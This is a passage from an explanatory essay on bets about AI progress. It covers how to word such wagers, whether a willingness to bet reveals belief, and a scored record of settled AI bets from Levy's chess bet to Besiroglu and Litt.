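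The exceptions are also vague. The car must handle all conditions except natural disasters and emergencies, so a car that stops in heavy snow might pass or fail depending on whether a blizzard counts as a disaster. "Commercially available" could mean a taxi ride or a car that people can buy. The terms set no maximum price or minimum number of cars, and they don't name a judge. Carmack's tweet, as quoted in Freethink's *Oculus exec bets $10,000 we'll have fully autonomous cars by 2030*, states the bet in one sentence. The definitions come from a post by Atwood, who is betting against Carmack.

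National Review describes a bet with a more practical test. Ryan Avent thought his infant daughter, who would turn 16 in 2026, would never need to learn to drive. Tim Lee doubted it, and they bet on whether people without a driver's license would have wide access to self-driving cars by then. Anyone can check whether a passenger needs a license, but "wide access" is vague. They could have defined it with a number, such as a driverless car arriving for 95 out of 100 trips requested at random times between random addresses in a city.

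That test would suit a bet about whether driverless taxis will be useful. Atwood bet because he thought people underestimated how hard full autonomy is, so he might reasonably prefer level 5, even though it is much harder to check.

### Published numbers and human judges

An official statistic is a free way to settle a bet, and neither bettor controls it, but they have to choose its time period carefully. In the comments on Remmelt and Abramovitch's bet, David Manheim said he would bet on US unemployment rising above 8 percent before the end of 2027. Vasco Grilo, who had bet with Colbourn on human survival, offered $10,000 against $5,000 that the *average* monthly rate for 2027 would not exceed 8 percent. Manheim accepted at a fifth of the stakes. If unemployment is 6 percent in the first half of 2027 and 9 percent in the second, Manheim's original prediction will be right, but he will lose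 the bet because the average will be 7.5 percent.

Reading a bet's terms literally can also produce a result that doesn't match what people thought they were betting on. In 2025, traders on the prediction market Polymarket spent more than $6 million betting that AI would be on the cover as *Time*'s Person of the Year. *Time* chose the "Architects of AI." 404 Media's *Architects of AI Wins Time Person of the Year* reports that Polymarket and its rival Kalshi both decided that bets on "AI" had lost. A market with thousands of strangers probably has to read its terms literally, but two people who know what they meant can agree in advance that a judge should follow the purpose of the bet when the wording gives an absurd result.

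Many capabilities have no official statistic, so someone has to judge them. Letting a bettor judge is easy but risky, as Scott Alexander found when he had to withdraw his first claim of victory in the image bet. If no outsider will judge, the bettor who does should have to rule against themselves in close cases, as Daniel Litt promised. The loser should also be able to appeal, as Barnett can against Bryan Caplan's grades.

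The bettors also have to decide whether AI must have performed a task or only be capable of it. Requiring a demonstration gives the judge something to examine, but a company may keep its best model private or see no reason to attempt the task. If capability is enough, as in Marcus and Brundage's bet, the judges have to estimate what AI could do if someone spent the necessary money. A reasonable compromise is to require a demonstration but let the side betting on faster progress arrange one at its own expense.

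### Partial success and early endings

In the growth bet, MacAskill's side loses $60,000 if growth is 14.9 percent and wins $240,000 if it is 15 percent, so a tenth of a percentage point changes its result by $300,000. The resource bet between Simon and Ehrlich had no such jump, because the loser paid in proportion to the change in prices.

The growth bettors could have done something similar. Suppose $30,000 changed hands for each percentage point above or below 12 percent, up to the present maximums. MacAskill's side would receive $90,000 at 15 percent growth and $87,000 at 14.9 percent, a difference hardly worth disputing. But the bet would have no single break-even probability. Each bettor would have to estimate the chances of 11 percent growth, 13 percent growth and so on, and readers would find the bet harder to interpret.

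A bet should also end once its result can no longer change. The growth bet can end early in MacAskill's favour, because his side can win in any quarter. The published terms of the crash bet include no such rule, so Abramovitch had to ask for his money when Remmelt's position became hopeless. It also helps to agree that a concession is final. When Barnett conceded his 2026 bet years early, one of the winners reserved the right to return the money if progress slowed.

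### Who holds the money?

In escrow, a third party holds both stakes until the bet is settled. This almost removes the risk that the loser won't pay, but it is expensive over a long period. If the growth bettors could earn 4 percent a year more elsewhere than in an escrow account, locking up $300,000 until early 2034 would cost them about $100,000 in total. They chose to rely on reputation instead, and called the bet an "honor commitment."

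A cheaper precaution is to ask for evidence that the other person can pay. Remmelt wanted proof that anyone who accepted his original offer had $25,000 in cash, or at least a good job and savings. This shows only that the person could pay at the start, so it is more useful for an 18-month bet than a seven-year one.

A long wager should specify exactly how its stakes will be adjusted for inflation. At 2.5 percent a year, Moll's $40,000 would grow to about $48,000 by the end of 2033 under the growth bet's terms. Carmack and Atwood say only that they may adjust their $10,000 in 2030 if both agree, which leaves the loser free to refuse.

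### Will a court enforce the bet?

A British court can enforce a bet, provided it is otherwise a valid contract. Section 335 of the *Gambling Act 2005* provides that a contract's connection with gambling "shall not prevent its enforcement." The rule took effect in England, Wales and Scotland on September 1, 2007. Part 17 of the Act, which contains the rule, also repealed an 1845 law that had made gaming contracts void. The gambling lawyer Rohsler, in *Commercial and Dispute Resolution*, thought people had largely overlooked the change while they argued about casinos and advertising.

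Section 335 removes only the objection that the contract is a bet. A court can still refuse to enforce a contract that is unlawful for another reason, and English courts generally require that the parties meant to be legally bound. Calling a bet an honor commitment suggests they didn't, so the growth bettors might have trouble suing each other even in an English court.

In the United States, whether a court will enforce a wager depends on the state. Many states treat private gambling contracts as void, often under statutes that descend from an English act of 1710, and some let losers sue to recover money they have already paid. Britain repealed the last of that act in its 2005 gambling reform. A court probably won't help an American winner collect, which makes escrow or a charity bet through Long Bets more attractive.

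### A model clause, and how to break it

Suppose Ann doubts that AI will soon be able to do a programmer's daily work, and Ben expects it to. In January 2027 they write:

> Ann pays Ben $3,000 if an AI system passes the following test by December 31, 2030. Otherwise Ben pays Ann $1,000. Both sums rise with US consumer prices. Carol chooses 100 new programming jobs, each of which a professional has finished within eight hours. The system gets one attempt at each job, without human help and with at most $100 of computing. It passes if at least 90 of its programs do everything the job description requires. Ben may call one test each calendar year, and he pays for it. Carol's decision is final, and Dev replaces her if she can't serve. If Ann or Ben dies, their estate takes over the bet. Either bettor may concede at any time, and a concession is final. Ann and Ben intend this agreement to be legally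 binding.

The odds and the deadline are clear, and the system can't have seen the answers because the jobs are new. Ben breaks even if he has a 25 percent chance of winning and the test costs nothing.

The test would cost $80,000, or 20 times the combined stakes, if the professionals took the full eight hours on each of the 100 jobs and charged $100 an hour. At that price Ben would never call a test, so Ann would win by default. Using 20 jobs and a pass mark of 18 would reduce the cost to $16,000, but a system that can do only 80 percent of such jobs would then pass about one time in five.

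Even with 100 jobs, a system can pass by luck. One that does 88 percent of such jobs correctly on average is below Ann and Ben's standard, yet it has about a one-in-three chance of scoring 90 or more. Ben can call four tests before the deadline. If he could afford them all, his chance of at least one pass would be 1 − (2/3)^4, or about 80 percent, without any progress in AI. Requiring a second pass on fresh jobs would reduce this to about 38 percent and double the cost of each success.

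A published benchmark would be much cheaper, because someone else pays to run it. Barnett and Besiroglu chose several for their milestones, and Barnett learned only afterward that one was easier than he had thought and that incorrect programs could pass another. Ann and Ben should at least read a sample of the questions before they sign.

The reference to professionals is another weak point. By 2030 most programmers will probably use AI, so a job that one of them finishes in eight hours could be far larger than Ann and Ben had in mind. Adding "without AI" would make the meaning clear, but Carol might struggle to find programmers who still work that way.

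Ben could also enter five different models that check one another's work, and Ann could object that this isn't "an AI system." In the wording Manifold reproduces, Barnett and Besiroglu avoided that argument by allowing "a model/ensemble of models."

Finally, Ben can test only systems he can access. If a company had a model that could pass but kept it private, Ann would win because the company chose not to release it. Adding "publicly available" before "AI system" wouldn't change the result, but Ben would know before he signed that he was also betting on companies' release decisions.

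## Does willingness to bet show what someone believes?

Willingness to bet is good evidence that a person takes a claim seriously, but it reveals little about how probable they think the claim is. A refusal usually reveals even less, because people have many reasons not to bet on things they believe. Bryan Caplan and other economists who defend betting have answers to most of those reasons, and their answers are most convincing for small bets between people who bet regularly.

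### Kant's ducats

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant called betting the usual "touchstone" of whether someone is really convinced. A man may state his opinion as if he couldn't be wrong, then turn out to be "persuaded enough for one ducat but not for ten." The larger stake makes him notice that he might be mistaken. Caplan, who has a low opinion of Kant, wrote in Econlib's *Advantage Kant* (2011) that the passage had raised it.

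Merle (2025), in *Kant's wager?*, treats betting as a test that can disprove conviction but not prove it, because people can accept a bet for other reasons. A refusal disproves conviction only if a convinced person would always bet, which is doubtful. Kant's man might be just as sure as before but unable to afford to lose ten ducats.

Kant also wrote that he might well bet everything he had that at least one of the visible planets was inhabited, if there were any way to find out. Spacecraft have since found no inhabitants. He may have been sincere, but a person's willingness to bet is evidence of what they believe, and only indirectly of whether it is true.

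### Belief as a price

In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti turned Kant's test into a way to measure belief. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if some event happens. On this theory, if $40 is the price at which you would either buy or sell the ticket, your degree of belief in the event is 40 percent.

A person's prices for related bets have to be consistent. Suppose Cara values a ticket on explosive economic growth by the end of 2030 at $40, and a ticket on the same growth by the end of 2033 at $30. An opponent can sell her the first ticket for $40 and buy the second from her for $30, so she pays $10 overall.

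| When growth arrives | Cara collects | Cara pays out | Her result after the $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | $100 | $100 | −$10 |
| 2031 to 2033 | $0 | $100 | −$110 |
| Later or never | $0 | $0 | −$10 |

Cara loses whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Her mistake was to think growth by 2030 more likely than growth by 2033, when any growth by 2030 is also growth by 2033. According to the Dutch book theorem, anyone whose betting prices break the rules of probability is open to a sure loss of this kind. Philosophers use the theorem to argue for probabilism, the view that rational degrees of belief obey those rules. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes probabilism as not especially controversial.

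The theorem is a good argument for consistency, but Cara could make her prices consistent and still be badly wrong about growth. The theorem also assumes that she will take either side of any bet at her stated price, which hardly anyone does. Ramsey thought betting was a sound but inexact way to measure belief. He pointed out that an extra dollar is worth less to a rich person, that some people are especially eager or reluctant to bet, and that the offer of a bet can change a person's mind.

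### Nate Silver's offer

In the last week before the 2012 US presidential election, the television host Joe Scarborough called the race a toss-up. The forecaster Nate Silver, whose model made Barack Obama the clear favorite, offered him an even bet in which the loser would give $1,000 to the Red Cross. The public editor of the *New York Times*, which hosted Silver's blog, objected that the offer would help critics portray Silver as a partisan.

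Alex Tabarrok defended Silver in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (Marginal Revolution, 2012), arguing that a bet costs people who don't mean what they say more than it costs people who do. Suppose two pundits both claim that an event has a 60 percent chance, but one privately puts it at 40. If both bet $1,000 at even odds that it will happen, the sincere pundit expects to gain $200 and the other expects to lose $200. That expected loss is the tax, but a pundit who values the attention from the claim at more than $200 will still accept it.

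Offering Scarborough even odds was a poor test of his sincerity, because someone who thinks a race is a toss-up expects neither to gain nor to lose from an even bet and so has no reason to accept one.

Tabarrok proposed a better test, under which Silver should have been willing to take either side of a bet at the odds his model implied, then between 3:1 and 4:1. If Silver had believed that Obama's chance of winning was 80 percent but published 95 percent, a critic could have bet $5 on Mitt Romney against Silver's $95, and Silver would have expected to lose $15 by his own estimate.

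Tabarrok also suggested that the *Times* bet part of Silver's salary at those odds, choose the side at random and tell him only after the election. He thought this would give Silver a strong incentive to be accurate, but choosing the side at random removes most of that incentive. Whatever probability Silver published, he would break even on average, because he would be equally likely to get either side of a mispriced bet. Publishing his true estimate would only reduce the size of his typical win or loss, from about $43 to $40 in the example above.

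### Should scholars have to bet?

In *Could Gambling Save Science*, the economist Robin Hanson (1990) complained that universities reward academics more for telling a good story than for being right. He wanted scholars to back their claims with at least token bets, and he found a precedent from about 1651. Chemical physicians, whom the medical schools had excluded, challenged the schools to divide several hundred poor patients by lot, treat half each and count the funerals, with each side depositing 300 florins. The wager was valuable mainly because its terms amounted to a randomized trial, which would have been informative whatever the physicians privately believed.

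Caplan defends the norm more fiercely. On Econlib in 2016, he called thinkers who won't bet on their opinions "tricksters, frauds, phonies, eels, and blowhards." In *The Silence of the Bets*, published on Bet On It, he argues that frivolous thinkers far outnumber serious ones, and that many of the frivolous would keep quiet if they were expected to bet. He has also sworn a "Bettor's Oath" not to shame anyone who loses to him, because he considers a person who bets and loses more honorable than one who never risks anything.

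Tyler Cowen, Tabarrok's co-author on the blog Marginal Revolution, feared that a duty to bet would become "a tax upon ideas." Caplan replied in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* (Bet On It) that such a duty taxes thinking out loud only when the thinker refuses to back down after good criticism. Farrell (2009), in *Cheap Talk*, wanted commentators who had urged a disastrous war to answer for it, but he also valued commentators as a source of new ideas, which a penalty for error might discourage.

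Sensible odds would remove some of that worry. Geologists dismissed Alfred Wegener's 1915 theory of continental drift as impossible. Hanson imagines Wegener offering to risk one unit to win four, which would have committed him only to claiming at least a 20 percent chance of being right. His opponents would have had to bet against him or accept that the theory deserved some attention. If bets had to be even, Wegener would have had to claim that he was probably right.

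### Risk and the value of money

A reader of Caplan's 2016 post objected that a confident person may decline a bet just because they dislike risk. This objection matters more for larger bets. Economists often assume that each doubling of wealth is equally valuable to a person. On that assumption, someone with $10,000 should accept an even bet of $100 if the chance of winning is above 50.25 percent. For a bet of $1,000 the threshold is 52.5 percent, and for $5,000 it is 63 percent.

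Risk aversion is therefore a poor excuse for refusing a small bet at favorable odds. The opposite objection to small bets is that $100 means nothing to a professor. Caplan answered on Econlib in 2010 that if the money meant nothing, people would bet readily, and in practice getting them to bet is "like pulling teeth." This is a fair reply to people who say they would bet if the stakes were lower. It doesn't show that the money stops them, since they may mind the embarrassment or the bother much more.

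A dollar may also be worth less to a bettor if AI makes everyone rich. In William MacAskill's bet on explosive growth, his side risks $60,000 to win $240,000, so it breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. If a dollar would be worth only half as much to him after that growth, the winnings are worth $120,000 in today's terms and the break-even chance rises to 60/(60 + 120), or 33 percent. Readers who ignore this would underestimate how confident he had to be.

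### Hedges

The economist Noah Smith made two bets, with pizza dinners as the stakes, on whether US inflation would exceed 5 percent by July 2015. He bet Brad DeLong that it would, getting odds of 50:1, and bet Patrick Chovanec that it wouldn't, giving odds of 25:1. If inflation had passed 5 percent, Smith would have won 50 dinners and owed 25. Otherwise, he would have won one and owed one.

Smith couldn't lose on the pair of bets, so they were attractive whatever he thought about inflation. Yet anyone who knew only about the bet with DeLong would have concluded that he put the chance of high inflation above 2 percent. Smith's *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013) concludes that a bet makes sense only as part of everything else a person owns or cares about. For example, he might bet on Sarah Palin becoming president so that the winnings would console him if she did. A programmer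 who dreads losing work to AI could bet on rapid AI progress for the same reason.

In his own proposal, Hanson suggested that a company founded to develop cold fusion could insure itself by betting that cold fusion isn't real. Anyone who took that bet at face value would think the founders didn't believe in their own business.

Tabarrok replied in Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* (2013) that such cases are unusual, because most personal bets are on questions that no other asset covers. For example, he once bet Caplan on how an expert would answer a question, a bet nobody could hedge elsewhere. Caplan argued in Bet On It's *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation* that most people don't think about their finances as a whole anyway, so when they bet on inflation, they consider only inflation.

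Cowen thinks investments reveal beliefs better than bets do. Caplan's best answer, in Econlib's *Bets Beat the Market Epistemically*, is that someone who expects unemployment to fall to 4 percent has no reason to buy shares if prices already reflect that fall, but does have a reason to bet against a person who denies it. Likewise, someone can expect an AI boom and own no AI shares because they think prices already reflect the boom.

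Smith and Cowen have shown that a bet can conceal a person's beliefs, but Caplan and Tabarrok are probably right that it usually doesn't. A reader can often tell whether a particular bet is likely to do so by asking what else the bettor stands to gain or lose from the event.

### Bets made for show

Cowen also complains, in a tweet that Smith quotes, that bets reveal "personality traits and public posturing." He compares small personal bets to loyalty to a sports team. In his 2013 reply on Marginal Revolution, he advises anyone who wants to know what a person really thinks to look at whom they married and how they spend their money and time. Smith's own bets illustrate Cowen's complaint. He says he bet with DeLong largely to publicize how low inflation was and to have an excuse to visit a pizzeria, and with Chovanec so that he could write about it.

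A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, described a bet as a way of buying persuasiveness. Suppose two engineers each propose a circuit. One bets that theirs will work, and the other provides a careful analysis. The bet doesn't prove that the first engineer believes the circuit will work, and even a sincere belief would be weak evidence unless that engineer is usually right. Another comment in the thread mentions suicide bombers, whose beliefs are no more likely to be true for being extremely sincere.

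A record of past bets is harder to dismiss than willingness to bet alone. Hanson describes Piers Corbyn, an astrophysicist with an unusual theory of the weather, who placed about 25 bets a month with a bookmaker and won 80 percent of them over six months. The official weather service, whose forecasts were used to set the odds, refused to make even token bets with him. Corbyn's wins were a reason to examine his theory, and his willingness to bet mattered mainly because it led to that record.

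### What the other person may know

Adverse selection is the danger that someone will accept your bet because they know something you don't. Suppose Ann and Ben both think a new AI model has a 50 percent chance of passing a test. Each then hears a separate private rumor that has a 60 percent chance of being right. Ann hears that the model will pass, raises her estimate to 60 percent and offers an even bet.

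1. Ben wants to accept only if he has heard that the model will fail.
2. If he accepts, Ann can therefore work out what he heard. Two equally reliable rumors cancel out, so her estimate returns to 50 percent.
3. Ben can work out from Ann's offer what she heard, so his estimate returns to 50 percent too.
4. Neither now expects to profit from an even bet, so they have no reason to make it.

If Ben works for the company and his information is right 90 percent of the time, his acceptance should lower Ann's estimate to 14 percent. An outsider who bets against someone at an AI company has good reason to worry that the other person has inside information.

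Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a general version, the no-trade theorem, in 1982. They assumed that people start from the same probabilities, reason correctly and have already made any trades they want for other reasons, such as insurance. Suppose two people want to bet and this is common knowledge, meaning that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Each must then expect to gain on average over all the situations in which both would agree to the bet. But they give those situations the same starting probabilities, and one person's gain is the other's loss, so the two averages can't both be positive.

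People bet all the time, so at least one of these assumptions often fails. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, for instance, started from different theories of how AI would develop. Other bettors overrate their own judgment or just enjoy betting. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler note that when people trade because their beliefs conflict, at least one side may be mistaken. They count a trade as a clear improvement only if both sides could justify it using the same belief. Insurance can meet that standard, but a bet made purely for profit can't, because no single probability gives both sides an expected gain.

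Adverse selection is a respectable reason to turn down a bet, but people who give it tend to overlook that it should also change the estimate they state. If Ben's eagerness to bet persuades Ann not to bet on her estimate of 60 percent, she should also stop telling everyone that the chance is 60 percent.

### Objections to gambling itself

Razib Khan wrote in Discover's *Nate Silver will tax your crap* that many people find betting on ideas transgressive. He doesn't, and he admits he came close to harassing commenters who doubted the 2012 polls but wouldn't bet against them. An Econlib post compares such pressure to eight-year-olds daring a boy to pull a girl's ponytail and calling him afraid if he refuses, when he may just be polite or kind.

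Some religions forbid gambling, and a believer who refuses to bet on AI for that reason reveals nothing about their views on it. Sending the winnings to charity satisfies some objectors but not all. Famous people also get too many challenges to consider each one. In *Some points on betting*, Dourado thinks a refusal still carries some information, but he concedes that the challenges may exhaust Cowen, who has more than 20 times as many Twitter followers as Dourado.

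### Can someone believe without betting?

The philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek object to defining belief by betting. They imagine a Zen monk who has no preferences. He may think rain is likely, but no bet could appeal to him because he doesn't care whether he wins. If he is possible, a degree of belief can't simply be a disposition to bet. Their argument refutes Ramsey and de Finetti's theory as a definition, but betting odds can still usefully measure belief in people who do want things, just as a thermometer measures temperature even though temperature isn't the height of a column of mercury.

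*The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* raises a difficulty that also affects ordinary bettors, which is that an event may be more or less likely to happen if you bet on it. Alexei Efros's gelato bet on learning without labels, for example, helped start his own research on the subject, so the odds he accepted don't show how likely he thought success was without a bet. Most people who bet on AI can't affect the result, but the head of an AI company who bet on AGI by 2029 could spend billions of dollars trying to win.

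### Do stakes make people more honest?

Tabarrok and Cowen disagreed partly about whether even small bets change what people say, which experiments can test. Tabarrok maintained that they do. Some of the best evidence comes from surveys in which Democrats and Republicans give different answers to factual questions, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. They may really believe different things, or they may be expressing support for their party.

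In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock, Alan Gerber and colleagues tested whether rewarding correct answers changes how people answer factual questions about politics. In one experiment, randomly chosen participants got a better chance of winning a $200 gift card for each correct answer. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers was about 55 percent smaller among them than among the other participants. In another experiment, paying cash for correct answers reduced the gap by about 60 percent, and adding a smaller payment for answering "don't know" brought the reduction to about 80 percent. Apparently, many participants had been giving answers even though they knew they didn't know the facts.

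This strongly supports the idea that small stakes make people more honest. But the participants could only gain money, and they answered in private. Someone who accepts a public bet can lose money and has an audience, which may make cheering for their own side more rewarding. Experimenters also have to prevent the hedging that Smith describes. He suggests designing the payments so that honest answers pay best, or having different people make the predictions and the investments.

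Stakes seem to matter less for accuracy when people have little reason to pretend. Before Camerer and colleagues tried to replicate 21 social-science studies from *Nature* and *Science*, they set up a market where researchers traded on which ones would replicate. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2018) praised the market's accuracy, but the traders' average answers to a survey they took before trading were nearly as accurate. Most of the market's success therefore came from asking well-informed people, and trading improved the predictions modestly.

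### Bets or scores?

Forecasters can also publish probabilities and have them graded with a scoring rule such as the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

The rule rewards honesty. Someone who believes an event has a 70 percent chance expects a score of

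0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

by forecasting 70 percent. Forecasting 50 percent would give 0.25, and claiming certainty would give 0.30. Tabarrok's blind bet for Silver is a Brier score in disguise. If the two stakes add up to $1, the square of whatever Silver wins or loses is exactly his Brier score.

| Problem | A single bet | Published probabilities with scores |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerating to get attention | Costs money | Costs only reputation, possibly years later |
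| Finding the exact belief | Gives only an upper or lower bound | Gives a number |
| Vague wording | An opponent has a reason to object | Forecasters may choose their own wording |
| Luck | Can easily decide the result | Matters less over many questions |
| No willing opponent | Prevents the bet | Makes no difference |

A forecaster can score well by choosing easy questions, so comparing scores is fair only between people who answered the same questions. Scores also work poorly for a claim like "AGI by 2029," which produces one result after several years, though a bet on that claim has the same problem.

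A forecaster can get much of the benefit of both methods by publishing a probability and offering to bet on either side of it. Someone who says 70 percent could offer to buy tickets for $65 and sell them for $75, where each ticket pays $100 if the event happens. If the forecaster wants to make money and has no hedge elsewhere, the two offers suggest they believe the probability is between 65 and 75 percent. The $10 gap also gives them some protection against an opponent who knows more.

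## What does the record of settled AI bets show?

Of the settled AI bets listed below, the side predicting slower progress won all five made before 2020, and the side predicting faster progress has won all six made since. This reversal is weaker evidence than it looks because several of the recent bets were decided by the same event, and because the faster side can win before a deadline, while the slower side normally has to wait for it.

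### Eleven settled bets

A bet qualifies for this table if it had two identifiable sides (pseudonyms count), a stake, and recorded terms about what AI would do by some date. The bettors must also have settled it by early December 2026, or the result must be clear from the terms. Partners on one side count as one bettor. The odds column gives the stake of the side that bet on faster AI progress first, and lists even odds where the record mentions only one sum.

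| Made | Faster side v. slower side | Claim | Odds | Deadline | Settled | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | McCarthy and others v. Levy | A program beats Levy at chess | Even | August 1978 | 1978, match | Slower |
| 1979 | McCracken v. Levy | The same | Even | 1984 | 1984, match | Slower |
| 1997 | Cook v. Tromp | A program beats Tromp at Go | Even | End of 2010 | December 2010, match | Slower |
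| 2014 | Efros v. Malik | Object detection without extra labels matches R-CNN | A gelato | September 2015 | September 2015, deadline | Slower |
| 2016 | Christiano v. about a dozen people | Self-driving taxis in ten US cities | Even | July 2023 | July 2023, deadline | Slower |
| 2022 | Yudkowsky v. Christiano | Math Olympiad gold | About 1:8 | End of 2025 | July 2025, result accepted | Faster |
| 2022 | Tomás B. v. Barnett and Besiroglu | Two of seven milestones | Even | January 2026 | 2023, concessions | Faster |
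| 2022 | Helm-Burger v. Barnett and Besiroglu | The same | 3:1 | January 2030 | 2023, concessions | Faster |
| 2022 | Alexander v. Vitor | Correct pictures for three of five prompts | Even | June 2025 | June 2025, judge | Faster |
| Early 2020s | A LessWrong user v. Vassar | Math Olympiad gold | Even | 2026 | July 2025, terms met | Faster |
| 2025 | Besiroglu v. Litt | Number theory papers of *Annals* quality | 1:3 | March 2030 | August 2026, concession | Faster |

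People who bet on slower AI progress won all four of the bets that ended before 2020, but those who bet on faster progress have won six of the seven that ended since.

Since 2020, the side betting on faster AI progress has won six bets and lost one. The loss was Paul Christiano's bet on self-driving cars, which was really about a dozen bets. In *Self-driving car bets* (2023), he explains that he made the first in early 2016 and kept making similar ones because everyone disagreed with him. Counting each one separately would change the record from 6–1 to roughly 6–12.

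The record also depends on which bets are included. Eliezer Yudkowsky lost several thousand dollars betting against AlphaGo in 2016. Counting that bet would give the faster side its only win in the early group, but it doesn't qualify because he mentioned it in passing, without its full terms. It is also unclear how many people took Barnett and Besiroglu's offer, because one reader thought he had accepted it while Barnett thought the reader had only expressed interest.

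These bets on AI's abilities are still open:

| Faster side v. slower side | Claim | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage v. Marcus | AI can do eight of ten listed tasks | End of 2027 |
| Barnett v. Caplan | AI gets As on five of six economics exams | January 2029 |
| Kurzweil v. Kapor | A machine passes a long Turing test | End of 2029 |
| Carmack v. Atwood | Fully self-driving cars are available in major cities | January 2030 |
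| Druggan v. Ludwig | Daniel Litt says AI has produced interesting mathematics | December 31, 2030 |

Other open bets, on economic growth, unemployment and human survival, have deadlines from 2027 into the 2040s. The last bet in the table comes from *2025 in AI predictions* and has $1,000 on each side. Michael Druggan is almost certain to win it, since Litt has already conceded his own bet. But the outcome depends on what Litt says on the final day, so Druggan may have to wait four more years for his money.

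### Why an early count favors the faster side

A claim that AI will do something by a certain year can come true on any day before the deadline, but it can't fail until the deadline passes. So every bet that ends early is a win for the side that predicted faster progress, unless that side conceded.

Suppose ten pairs of people make even bets, each about a different ability that AI might gain within ten years. The bets are fair, and AI gains five of the abilities, in years 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. It doesn't gain the other five.

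| Time of the count | Faster side's wins | Slower side's wins | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of year 2 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| End of year 6 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| End of year 9 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| After the deadline | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Neither side has better judgment, but the faster side wins all five bets that settle by the end of year 9. Anyone who looked only at those settled bets would see a record that has a 1 in 32 chance of occurring if the bets are even and independent.

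The prediction site Manifold ran a market called *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI*, with a deadline at the end of 2025. The IOI is the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for high school students. The market resolved as yes in April 2025. One trader had bet no on a version with a deadline one year later, and lost about 20 months early. Traders who bet yes could not have lost either market that early, because neither deadline had passed.

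David Levy's first chess bet shows how long someone who bets on slow AI progress may have to wait to win. The bet ran for ten years, and he won it in the last days. The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes him as saying that until 1977 no program was good enough to make a formal match worthwhile. Someone counting settled AI bets that year would have missed his win.

The simplest way to correct for early settlement is to count only bets whose deadlines have passed, including any that were settled early. That excludes the bets won by Helm-Burger and Besiroglu, which both had deadlines in 2030. The faster side's record on bets made since 2020 then falls from 6–0 to 4–0, so early settlement doesn't explain the whole streak. Scott Alexander's win is the least affected by early settlement, because he and Vitor had fixed a test date and Alexander's attempt to claim victory before then had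 failed.

### Missing bets and shared causes

Winners have more reason than losers to write about a bet. Alexander published a whole post on Astral Codex Ten gloating about his win, while acknowledging that this was probably bad form. But Christiano, Barnett and Litt all wrote openly about losing. Selective reporting may therefore distort this record less than most, though nobody can count the bets whose losers kept quiet.

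Bets that nobody accepted are a bigger gap in the record. In 2024, Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet against AI becoming smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Marcus would have won on his own reading of the claim. *2025 in AI predictions* also quotes the programmer Victor Taelin, who was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company, HOC, would have AGI by the end of 2025, and judges his forecast false. Taelin defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. If both offers had been accepted, those betting on slower progress would have two recent wins.

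The six recent wins are also far from independent. The same Olympiad result in July 2025 decided both Yudkowsky's bet and the one against Michael Vassar. Barnett and Besiroglu lost two bets on a single list of milestones, which also included Olympiad gold. All six bets depended on large neural networks continuing to improve, so the side betting on faster progress could have lost most of them in a general slowdown.

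Christiano lost a dozen bets because companies had not put self-driving taxis in ten cities. Since the same outcome settled all of them, his opponents' wins provide little more evidence than a single win would have.

Some people have bet both for and against faster AI progress. Christiano took the faster side on cars and the slower side on mathematics, and lost both bets. Besiroglu lost when he bet against the milestones and won when he bet on the *Annals* papers. They were judging particular claims and deadlines, so it is risky to treat the totals as a contest between two fixed camps.

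### Scoring by odds

A win at long odds is better evidence of judgment than a win that both sides considered nearly certain. To score a bet, suppose the two stakes add up to one unit. If *b* is a bettor's break-even probability, the bettor gains 1 − *b* by winning and loses *b* by losing. A bettor whose real chance of winning is *b* then has an average score of

*b* × (1 − *b*) − (1 − *b*) × *b* = 0.

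The best example of a nearly worthless win comes from outside AI. In *My Complete Bet Inventory*, Caplan lists a bet in which he risked $200 to win $1 that Ron Paul would not be the next US president. He needed a 99.5 percent chance of winning to break even, so his win scores only 0.005. Yet it counts as a full win in the perfect record that Caplan described on Econlib as a sign of "superior knowledge and judgment."

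The AI bets were more informative:

| Bet | Faster side's break-even probability | Faster side's score |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky v. Christiano | 11% | +0.89 |
| Besiroglu v. Litt | 25% | +0.75 |
| Tomás B. v. Barnett and Besiroglu | 50% | +0.50 |
| Alexander v. Vitor | 50% | +0.50 |
| Helm-Burger v. Barnett and Besiroglu | 75% | +0.25 |
| Christiano's car bets, counted once | 50% | −0.50 |

The total is +2.39, so the faster side did well even after allowing for the odds. Yudkowsky's win is worth more than three times Helm-Burger's, although they would be equal in a simple count of wins.

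If the five winning bets had been independent, bettors with no special insight would have had about a 1 in 190 chance of winning them all. But if the same cause decided all five, the chance could be as high as 11 percent, the lowest break-even probability among them. The true chance is probably in between, so luck is an unlikely but not absurd explanation.

Scoring by odds still doesn't account for how each bet was won. Levy beat the program Cray Blitz 4–0 in 1984, but according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, two of the program's losses were due to hardware failures. His victory was therefore less convincing than the score suggests, though he also won the other two games.

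### Forecasts that nobody bet on

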